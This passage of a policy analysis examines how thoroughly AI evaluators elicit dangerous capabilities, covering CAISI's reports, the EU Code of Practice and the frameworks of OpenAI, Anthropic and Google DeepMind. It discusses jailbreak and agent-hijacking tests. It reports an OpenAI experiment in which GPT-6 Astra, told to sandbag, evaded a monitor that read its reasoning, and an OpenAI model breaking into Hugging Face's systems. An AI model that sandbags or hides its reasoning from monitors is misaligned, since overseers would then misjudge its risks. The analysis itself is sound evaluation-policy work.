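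The same detail suggests that CAISI may not have elicited every model equally well. CAISI appears to have reused its May results for the other models, since the scores of GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro agree to within rounding on all eight benchmarks that the two reports share. Z.ai's prompt was probably not among the settings in May, because GLM-5.2 came out in June. GLM-5.2 therefore had a prompt chosen for it, and readers can't tell whether the other models had an equally good one. The effect on the overall ranking is small because the scores are so close to 100%, but it might be larger on a harder benchmark.

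CAISI also warns in both reports that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. This means CAISI's setup gets less out of these models than other evaluators' setups do. The warning is useful, but it would be more useful if CAISI gave the size of the gap, because readers could then guess at the shortfall on tests where only CAISI publishes results.

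### Steps toward the maximum

In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI switched off the American models' external filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers, to "enable measurement of maximal capabilities". It tested only versions of the American and Chinese models that kept the refusals their developers had trained into them.

On ExploitBench this probably made little difference for GLM-5.2. The benchmark asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI checked ten of the tasks for refusals and found none, although GLM-5.2 turned down most requests that stated a malicious purpose. It is unclear how much training on hacking tasks would have added, which CAISI could have tested because it had the weights. "Maximal" in this report therefore means the most a model does with a plain scaffold and a fixed budget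 once the filters are off, which is well short of what NIST means by "maximize" in Practice 4.1.

In its safeguard tests, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards, and picked the most effective one for each model. With GLM-5.2, even the best jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answers to malicious cyber requests. An evaluator who relied on such prompts alone to measure capability would get past some refusals but collect worse answers, and might mistake them for evidence that the model is less capable. CAISI notes that people who run an open model themselves can remove its refusals by other means, so these results show only a lower bound on how easy misuse is.

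CAISI took more care over elicitation in its agent hijacking tests than in its capability tests. To test whether outsiders could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in its emails and documents, it tried 31 public attacks, selected the best one for each model and situation on a development set, and measured that attack on a separate test set "to simulate real attacker threat models". NIST's cyber appendix describes the same procedure for scaffolds. CAISI reports nothing similar for its capability tests, which used one basic agent for nearly every task.

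None of the three 2026 reports measures how much a model could help with a biological or chemical weapon. The GLM-5.2 report includes a set of sensitive biology questions, but CAISI scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. A long, confident, wrong answer would therefore count against a model more than a short, correct one. The documentation requested in the chemical and biological appendix doesn't apply to any evaluation CAISI published in 2026.

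### One success in ten

UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release, before Moonshot had published the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests. They found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

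The comparison with American models depends on the averages, and its conclusion is sound. The single success matters more for judging danger. The institutes concluded from it that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody has given it initial access. That conclusion doesn't depend on how hard they tried, because more effort couldn't undo the success. If every attempt had failed, the amount of effort would have mattered, because a model with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten attempts 35% of the time.

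One in ten is also a very rough estimate, and the usual 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes say a real attack would be harder because their network has no active defenders, doesn't penalize noisy behavior, and contains an attack path that its builders put there. They don't mention that an attacker might do better than they did, for example by building a scaffold for the model or fine-tuning it once the weights were released.

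The missing setup details make one small discrepancy hard to explain. On ExploitBench, the Kimi K3 report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24%, while the GLM-5.2 report, dated two weeks earlier, gives it 21.4%, with an error of 0.9 points. The difference may come from a changed budget, a different version of the software or new runs, but the Kimi K3 report describes no scaffold. Kimi K3's 32% is ahead of either figure, but if the scores had been closer, the order of the two models could have depended on which setup the institutes used.

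Readers can also learn from where models fail. In the Kimi K3 report, the institutes count the ExploitBench tasks on which models reached each stage of building an attack. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. These counts are more informative than a single percentage because they point to a particular missing skill that an evaluator could try to elicit. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that evaluators who look only at the final answer can miss a huge mistake the agent made on the way. None of the three reports explains why attempts failed, so readers can't tell spurious failures from real ones.

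### The evaluations nobody can read

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Some were of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By then the institute had published only five reports on particular models, including two from 2024. It published two more in July before publication stopped.

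CAISI's unpublished tests probably involved stronger elicitation than its published ones. It had little or no cooperation from the Chinese companies, whereas American developers gave it versions closer to helpful-only models, and its agreements with them allow testing in classified settings. The plain ReAct agent in the DeepSeek report is therefore probably not the best CAISI can do. Even so, the private tests may not have been thorough, since CAISI has a small budget and the developers control what access it gets.

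Secrecy is reasonable here because a report on an unreleased model could expose trade secrets, and a detailed account of how to get a weapon design out of a model would be dangerous. But if a developer announces that CAISI tested its model and found no serious problem, buyers and legislators learn at most a score, and nothing about the effort behind it. CAISI could publish the scaffold type, token budget, number of attempts, handling of refusals and hours of work for each test without releasing any results.

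## What the EU Code of Practice requires

CAISI's published reports omit much of the information readers need to judge how hard it tried to elicit a model's capabilities. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to give a regulator that kind of information and to meet a stated standard for elicitation.

### Who signs and what signing means

The Code accompanies the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The final text dates from July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with elicitation. It applies to providers of models "with systemic risk", which are broadly the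 most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Signatories must assess four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. Loss of control falls outside NIST AI 800-1, which is about deliberate misuse.

Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to these providers whether they sign or not. The experts who chaired the drafting call the chapter "a way" of complying with one subset of those duties, in a statement posted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Providers can rely on the chapter for this purpose, according to the Commission's page on the Code, which the law firm Sidley has reproduced. However, according to the first objective in the European Commission's *Code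 of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore still find that a signatory had not complied even if it followed every measure, although the signatory would start from a better position than a company using its own method.

### The standard for elicitation

Before placing a model on the EU market, signatories must complete a full risk assessment, including evaluations that meet Appendix 3. The "lighter-touch" tests they run at other points in the model's life need not meet Appendix 3. Signatories therefore can't clear a new model for release based on lighter-touch tests alone, whereas a developer following NIST's staged approach might.

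Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimize the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during evaluations. It gives sandbagging as an example of deception, which the Code's glossary defines to include a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming. Appendix 3.2 doesn't prescribe a method for dealing with sandbagging, but fine-tuning was the most dependable one in the studies described earlier.

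The Code then lists six factors in elicitation: test-time compute (the inference budget), rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, and a test that reaches the limit may stop early. The list follows the words "such as", so a signatory that skips fine-tuning has not automatically broken its commitment, but it would have to explain how it minimized under-elicitation without fine-tuning.

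The first of two minimum requirements is to match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the signatory's own risk scenarios. NIST's threat-actor standard is similar, but NIST accepts a gap between evaluators' and actors' capabilities as long as evaluators account for it, whereas signatories promise to close it. Even if a developer's only scenario involved an amateur typing plain questions, the developer would still have to use state-of-the-art elicitation unless a less advanced method could "conclusively" rule out the risk.

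The second requirement is to match the context in which people will use the model, including its scaffolding and tools. Signatories have to consider products they plan or are considering, as well as products built on similar models, if they know of them and can't exclude a similar use of their own model. A company that releases a chatbot while its rivals' models run inside coding assistants would therefore have to test its model with a comparable assistant. This requirement would also rule out the kind of setup that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

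Appendix 3.2 gives no figures for the resources of a misuse actor. The closest figures are in a glossary entry on protecting models from theft, which describes outside attackers comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ten people working for 60 business days would put in 600 person-days, compared with 80 for four evaluators working for 20 business days. The evaluators could plausibly match such a group's skills and methods but not its hours, and the text does not specify whether "capabilities" includes hours.

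Signatories can use the safety margin to make up part of the difference. Measure 4.1 requires them to include a margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, while NIST only suggests one. The margin must account for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that people get around. Using a single margin makes double counting less likely than NIST's two separate allowances do, but the Code sets no minimum size for it.

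### Validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is accurate for the test setting. The glossary lists ways to show it, such as large enough samples, close inspection of transcripts, repeated runs with different prompts and safeguards, and keeping test data out of training. A canary string, a unique marker in a benchmark's files, can help with the last of these by letting developers find the files and remove them from training data.

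For external validity, a signatory can document how its test environment differs from the real world. CAISI did some of this for Kimi K3 when it noted that the simulated network had no defenders.

Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results under the same conditions. One way to show it is to securely release the evaluation's data, code and elicitation techniques to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Because this release is confidential, a developer has little excuse for withholding its methods on safety grounds.

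### People, time, computation and access

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Examples of suitable qualifications include a PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years in a relevant field. None of these is specific to elicitation, so a team could qualify without having built a scaffold.

Evaluation teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyze their tests. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete just the elicitation within a month, so 20 business days would be tight for a new test.

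Signatories must budget enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They must also fund engineers to find and fix software bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". METR's guidelines call for similar fixes, but under the Code the developer commits to funding them.

Access can include the model's internal signals, raw output scores and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The phrase "if it exists" weakens the commitment, because a signatory may never have made a helpful-only model. Such a signatory would struggle to meet the elicitation standard with a model that refuses the test questions. Signatories also weigh the risk that wider access poses to the model's security.

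Outside evaluators must also test the model, with resources on the same terms, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. The second is for a signatory that searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That signatory must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. The first exception depends partly on light benchmarks, on which the new model must score no higher than the reference model, so weak elicitation of the new model would help it qualify. The Code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a margin wide enough to allow for measurement error.

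After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. They can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. NIST only suggests such access. A firm right to it could let outside teams check a developer's claim that little capability remained undiscovered.

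Measure 8.3 lists incentives and independence for the staff who assess risk, though only as an example of a healthy risk culture. This would cover the people who elicit capabilities, so it is relevant to the conflict of interest that Practice 4.1 of AI 800-1 does not address.

### What the Model Report must say

Signatories must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they release a model, though the office may accept an interim version and allow 15 more business days for the full one. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks and explain how the signatory elicited the model and ran and scored the tests. It must also describe the evaluation teams' access and resources, compare the risks with safeguards in place and with the model "fully elicited", and give details of the safety margin.

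The Code also requires at least five random samples of model inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples are enough to reveal a fault that affects most runs, but they can easily miss a rarer one. If hidden refusals spoiled 10% of the runs, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none appeared in the five samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would need 29 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

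Companies give the AI Office unredacted reports, except where national security law requires redactions. They publish a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Smaller companies may give less detail.

### The Code and NIST's draft side by side

The table compares the Code with the second draft of AI 800-1, the NIST document closest to it in purpose. Everything in the NIST column is voluntary. "Suggestion" marks places where NIST writes "may" or "can", and "example" marks an elicitation method or document that is mentioned but not required.

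| | NIST AI 800-1, second draft | EU Code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Recommendation: maximize performance by "adjusting prompts" | Example: "prompt engineering" |
| Scaffolding | Recommendation: adjust "software scaffolding" | Example, plus a commitment to match the expected use, such as "equivalent scaffolding" |
| Tools | Suggestion: "tools comparable to what a human expert would use" | Example, plus the same commitment to match the expected use |
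| Fine-tuning | Recommendation: "fine-tuning the model" | Example: "conducting fine-tuning" |
| Inference budget | Suggestion: "consider documenting or controlling for costs" | Example: "adapting test-time compute"; commitment: "adequate compute budgets" |
| Sandbagging | Not mentioned | Commitment: "minimise the risk of model deception" |
| Resources | Recommendation: "account for that gap" between evaluators and threat actors | Commitment: "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" |
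| Reporting | Example: a description "in enough detail to reproduce it" | Commitment: tell the AI Office "how the model was elicited" |

The first four rows are nearly the same apart from their force. A developer that took NIST's "maximize" seriously would already be doing most of what Appendix 3.2 requires. The larger differences are in the last three rows. NIST gives more help with method, mainly in its cyber appendix. The Code has little practical advice of that kind, so a signatory could reasonably use the NIST draft as a manual for meeting its commitment under the Code.

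### What "state of the art" can mean

Elicitation methods change every few months, so a commitment to use the state of the art requires different methods over time. The think tank interface explains this wording as a regulator's dilemma, since specific rules can be obsolete before they take effect and vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance looks like. The Act uses broad terms that the Code was supposed to make specific, but the Code does so mostly without numbers. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already told readers not to expect performance indicators in the final text.

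The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology. This goes beyond best practice, so developers can't lower the standard by all agreeing to test lightly.

For example, AISI reported in March 2026 that recent models benefit from much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. A developer that used a typical budget in January 2026 could say that it had followed common practice and that nobody had yet published better evidence. By December, that argument would be much weaker, at least for hacking tests. The developer could still argue that larger budgets cost too much, since signatories recognize the principle that assessment should be proportionate to the risk.

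The definition is more workable if it means that evaluators should use what a competent team could have known about and applied at the time. Taken literally, it would require a developer to adopt a method published the week before a model's release. Measure 7.6 covers later discoveries by requiring Signatories to update the Model Report when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Possible reasons include a material improvement in evaluation methods, new tools and more inference compute. For their most capable models, Signatories must also update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

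The developer makes the first decision about what counts as state of the art. Measure 10.1 requires the developer to keep a justification for relying on a particular method and show it to the AI Office on request. The office can disagree, and the EU's courts would settle any dispute that reached them.

Shared reference texts could reduce disagreement. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, although METR cautions that the template may not fully adhere to the chapter. The EU is a member of NAAIMES, whose July 2026 guide is an obvious source on prompts and data splits. But the guide leaves out fine-tuning and most agent-specific guidance, so a signatory that followed only the guide would probably fall short of Appendix 3.2.

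CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence norms elsewhere. That description fits the commitments on access, staffing and reporting, which are concrete enough to check. For elicitation, the chapter sets a clear goal but lets developers decide how to reach it.

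The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight American and Chinese developers had reported about their tests with the Code's Appendix 3.2. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) does the same for the Code's provisions on outside evaluators. These comparisons cover only what developers publish, so a thorough evaluation with a thin public summary would look poor.

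### Enforcement

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market when the rules took effect have a further year, until August 2027, according to Hill.

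Access to the model would be the most useful of these powers in a dispute about elicitation. A request for information would provide the developer's own account, which may be complete and still describe a weak test. With access, the AI Office could have its own evaluators try to raise the score. If a developer reported 36% on a hacking benchmark and a second team reached 55% with methods available at the time, the office would have good evidence of under-elicitation without having to define the state of the art. If the second team did no better, that would be evidence in the developer's favor.

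Outsiders will find it hard to tell how the office interprets "state of the art." Most of the evidence is in Model Reports and supporting records, which the Commission must keep confidential, and a developer that reruns a test after a question from the office may never say so publicly.

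## What developers' own frameworks promise

Signatories to the EU Code explain their elicitation to a regulator in confidence. Most leading developers also publish a safety framework in which they name the dangerous capabilities they test for, set thresholds, and promise safeguards for any model that crosses one. Weak elicitation can undermine this promise by producing scores too low to trigger the safeguards.

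METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers. Seven address capability elicitation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic and Naver do not, and the first three are also missing from METR's list of policies that say how often the company tests. Policies that address elicitation can still lack detail. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised that the version it tests would account for the tools and scaffolds a threat actor could find. This is close to NIST's threat-actor standard, but the framework gives no figures for time, tokens or attempts.

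### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each category, High and Critical. A model that reaches High makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could open a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

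OpenAI intends its tests to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. It lists the means:

- the highest-capability system settings
- a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions
- the best scaffolds available at the time
- further measures to match the attacker's expected access, such as fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights

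The adversary depends on the threshold. For biology, it is a novice with a basic technical background at the High level and an expert trying to develop a novel threat at the Critical level.

The list leaves out prompting and doesn't specify how many tokens or attempts a test should allow. "Highest settings" partly covers the inference budget, because the setting affects how much computation goes into each answer, but an attacker can also run the same setting 500 times. OpenAI has not always tested the highest setting. In August 2025, four months after publishing the framework, it wrote in GPT-5's system card that it had not rerun its safety evaluations on the "pro" setting, which uses extra computation in parallel. It considered the results for the ordinary thinking model strong proxies, which may have been true, but only a test could have confirmed it.

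OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, and promises to include this uncertainty in its assessments, but doesn't specify how large an adjustment to make. If a model scored 36% and the danger level were 50%, an evaluator following the framework would know that the true figure is probably higher than 36%, but not whether to add 2 points or 20.

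OpenAI lists sandbagging as one of five "Research Categories", which it studies but does not yet track with thresholds. If a model sandbags, OpenAI's listed responses are to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored, and both depend on someone noticing the sandbagging.

OpenAI's framework calls for a new test when a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that the company's existing safeguards don't cover. Examples are a new frontier model, a much more capable agent, and opening an old model to fine-tuning. Small updates count if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, although OpenAI may not discover such a gain unless it tests. For models already on the market, OpenAI promises to watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess "as needed", with no deadline.

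OpenAI starts testing with automated evaluations and sets a warning score for each in advance. If a model stays below all of these scores, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, may conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold and recommend no further action. The panel can also ask for "deep dives" such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. Much like NIST's staged testing, this process can miss a capability if elicitation in the first stage is poor.

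OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the plan on 18 August, after Astra had neared the Critical level in cybersecurity and an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists changes to monitoring, to safeguards during training, and to the amount of computation OpenAI uses to understand how its systems reason. None of these changes concerns how hard OpenAI tries to raise a model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities.

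OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing thresholds. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify this. That would add a trigger well before release. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new Preparedness Framework up to 9 November, so the April 2025 text appears to remain in force.

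### Anthropic's triggers and what replaced them

Under the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic used to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. For example, a developer that doubles the computation and makes each unit twice as productive has raised effective compute fourfold.

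The last edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model's effective compute reached four times that of the most recent fully assessed model, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Version 2, from October 2024, had kept the fourfold trigger and extended the earlier three-month period to six months.

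The compute trigger covered improvements to the model, and the six-month trigger covered better ways of using an unchanged model. Anthropic used calendar time for the second because it had no good measure of how much elicitation methods had improved. But one new technique can be worth more than a fourfold increase in training computation, as most were in the survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues. If someone published such a technique a week after an assessment, Anthropic could still have waited nearly six months to reassess the model.

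Anthropic's terms were otherwise strict. It assumed that attackers might get past safeguards or steal the weights, so it tested models without their safety training. It promised to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. OpenAI promises to fine-tune models beyond removing refusals only when it expects outsiders to have fine-tuning access, a limit that makes sense only if nobody steals the weights.

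Anthropic's margin was vaguer. The company informally forecast how much the scores would rise with further elicitation before the next assessment. An early text of version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but did not specify a distance.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the assessment procedure, including its fourfold and six-month triggers, with Risk Reports, which Anthropic said it would publish every three to six months. In April, version 3.1 clarified how Anthropic defines the threshold for AI research and development. The latest known text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It has sections on the timing, contents and publication of Risk Reports, but none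 devoted to capability assessment.

A scheduled report is easier to check than a compute ratio, because anyone can see whether the report has appeared, while only Anthropic could calculate its effective compute. But the schedule only sets when Anthropic makes its argument about risk, so a report can appear on time and still rely on old or cursory tests. Version 3 partly addresses this with rules on external review, including who can be a reviewer and what access reviewers get. A good reviewer could ask how long the team spent trying to raise a low score, but would also need the model to find out what the team missed.

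### Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum

The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) are Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. The 2025 levels for weapons concerned help to people with limited resources, so Google DeepMind assumed a weaker attacker than Anthropic did when Anthropic allowed for stolen weights.

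DeepMind's margin comes from early-warning evaluations, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies mitigations before that point. The alert has to come early enough to cover both the next model's progress and better elicitation of the current one. In its first framework, from May 2024, DeepMind aimed to test for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version replaced these intervals with a promise of regular evaluations. In it, DeepMind also said it would try to equip models with suitable scaffolding and other augmentations, so that the tests would reflect the systems people were likely to build. This is close to the EU's requirement to match the expected use, although a product team and an attacker may build quite different systems.

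Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, this improves the framework, but the new governance section is thin and DeepMind still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to others.

The previous version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers readers to the technical reports of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's guidance on capability assessment treats elicitation as part of a sound test. The guidance is voluntary and, like the frameworks, lets each developer decide how much effort to put into elicitation. It can spread good methods among the members, but the companies that would have to meet a minimum standard also write the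 guidance.

### What OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. More elicitation could not have lowered the cybersecurity rating, but it might have raised the other two.

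OpenAI writes that it tried various scaffolds and prompts where relevant, and that the results are a lower bound because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more capability. This is candid and matches the framework. But the card doesn't estimate how much more, so a reader can't tell whether the scores that fell short did so by a comfortable margin.

Astra refused or only partly answered many questions in the four tests for the High level in biology. OpenAI reported each score twice, once counting these answers as wrong and once as right. The middle column of the table, calculated from those two figures, gives the approximate score with the refused questions left out.

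| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | OpenAI's warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The test of tacit knowledge is the only one where the scoring of refusals determines whether Astra lands above or below the experts, who scored 80%. Astra scores 63.3% if refusals count as wrong, compared with the higher figure of 90%, a difference of 16 of the test's 60 questions. OpenAI acted on the higher figure and treated the model as High, which is the cautious choice.

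OpenAI calls the higher figure a conservative upper bound, but it accounts only for refusals. On the published protocols, Astra would stay below the warning level even if every refused answer had been right, but a better scaffold might still have raised the score. The framework also envisages a version that almost never refuses, and Astra refused a substantial share of the tacit-knowledge questions. OpenAI had a helpful-only version and used one for some of the Critical tests. Running it on these four tests would have shown what the model knew, rather than only a range.

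The adjustment also makes comparisons between models unreliable, because a model that refuses more gets a higher adjusted score even if it is no more capable. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* argues that the few large jumps in the biology scores are probably artifacts of the adjustment, and that these tests, if anything, lowered its author's estimate of the model. OpenAI attributes the jumps mostly to safety training.

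**Biology at the Critical level.** Astra fell short on all four current tests, which measure skills such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function. OpenAI also ran three of them on a helpful-only version, which did slightly better than the ordinary model on two and worse on the third (0.35 against 0.40, with a warning level of 0.60). OpenAI reported the better score for that third test, much as NIST advises when configurations give conflicting results.

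Astra came closest to a warning level when predicting whether altered virus shells would package correctly. It scored 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. Because the two models differ in strength, their nearly equal scores may reflect a limit on what anyone can predict from the data, or a limit of the setup. OpenAI could have tested the second explanation by changing the setup substantially, for instance with fine-tuning, but the card describes no such attempt.

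In a fifth test, which OpenAI is retiring, the model had to pick out the protein that binds to a target from five candidates. Both Astra and its helpful-only version scored 0.0%, against 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't explain the zeros, but it reports that some interim versions of the model had inferred from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true", that only one candidate was correct. When a stronger model scores below its predecessor, evaluators should check the test for problems before drawing conclusions about the model.

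**Cybersecurity.** OpenAI's strongest elicitation was in its expert-led tests. Astra worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at the highest reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a problem). Experts supervised it but could not offer ideas. It took 29 hours to break into a browser build that lacked some of the public version's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained elevated privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

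A test that stopped after a day would have recorded no success against the browser. The ban on help from experts suits the Critical threshold, which concerns what a model can do without human intervention. But a state agency's specialists would steer the model away from dead ends, so the same setup would understate what that kind of attacker could achieve.

OpenAI also warned that Astra's score on ExploitBench may be too high. The model got 100% even at the lowest effort tested, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

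OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to test whether the company could detect it. Astra's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its private reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately missed. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate misses. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

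Astra did this when instructed to, and OpenAI does not report that it sandbags without instruction. Still, the result weakens the framework's promise, since a team that can't detect sandbagging won't know when to switch to a method that overcomes it. Training on the task doesn't depend on detection, and it is the most dependable remedy in the research on locked and sandbagging models. OpenAI's account of its capability tests mentions fine-tuning only as something that could bring out more capability.

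**Outside testers.** Three organizations tested Astra before release, with different access.

| Tester | Subject | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, with OpenAI's production filters off |
| Irregular | Hacking | Isolated environments without public internet access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning | Limited testing time; no agent-based tests completed |

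SecureBio had roughly the access that the EU Code lists for outside evaluators. Its refusal-corrected scores exclude refused questions, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's adjusted scores. As stated in the card, the UK institute's result covers only part of its subject because the institute ran out of time for the tests closest to real use. OpenAI did more for Astra than it had promised in its framework, which commits it to outside capability tests only if it decides that a deployment warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

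### The frameworks beside NIST's draft

OpenAI's framework is the easiest to compare with the second draft of AI 800-1 because its evaluation section covers many of the same topics as Practice 4.1.

| | NIST AI 800-1, second draft | OpenAI's framework | OpenAI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in capability tests | Not mentioned | A version that almost never refuses | Stricter |
| Sandbagging | Not mentioned | Overcome it or assume an upper bound | Stricter |
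| Scaffolds | Adjust them to maximize performance | The best available | About the same |
| Prompting | Adjust prompts to maximize performance | Not mentioned | Silent |
| Fine-tuning for capability | Recommended as a way to maximize performance | Depends on the attacker's expected access | Looser |
| Inference budget | Consider what a threat actor would spend | Highest settings; no tokens or attempts | Mixed |
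| Missed capability | Estimate the gap; consider a safety margin | Treat results as a lower bound | Looser |
| When to test | During training, after it, and on integration into a product | On a new or changed deployment; during development if forecasts justify it | Looser |

OpenAI goes further than NIST on the two problems that come from the model's own behavior, refusing and underperforming, probably because a developer encounters refusals every time it runs such a test. NIST asks for more on problems that come from the evaluator's limits, such as the size of the gap and the timing of tests. NIST's recommendations are voluntary, while a company that breaks its own published promise at least has to explain itself.

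Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was closer to NIST on the gap because it included a forecast, and stricter on timing because it had a deadline. OpenAI's framework, like Practice 4.1, sets no minimum effort for elicitation and doesn't address the incentives of the people who do it.

### Who should decide how much effort is enough

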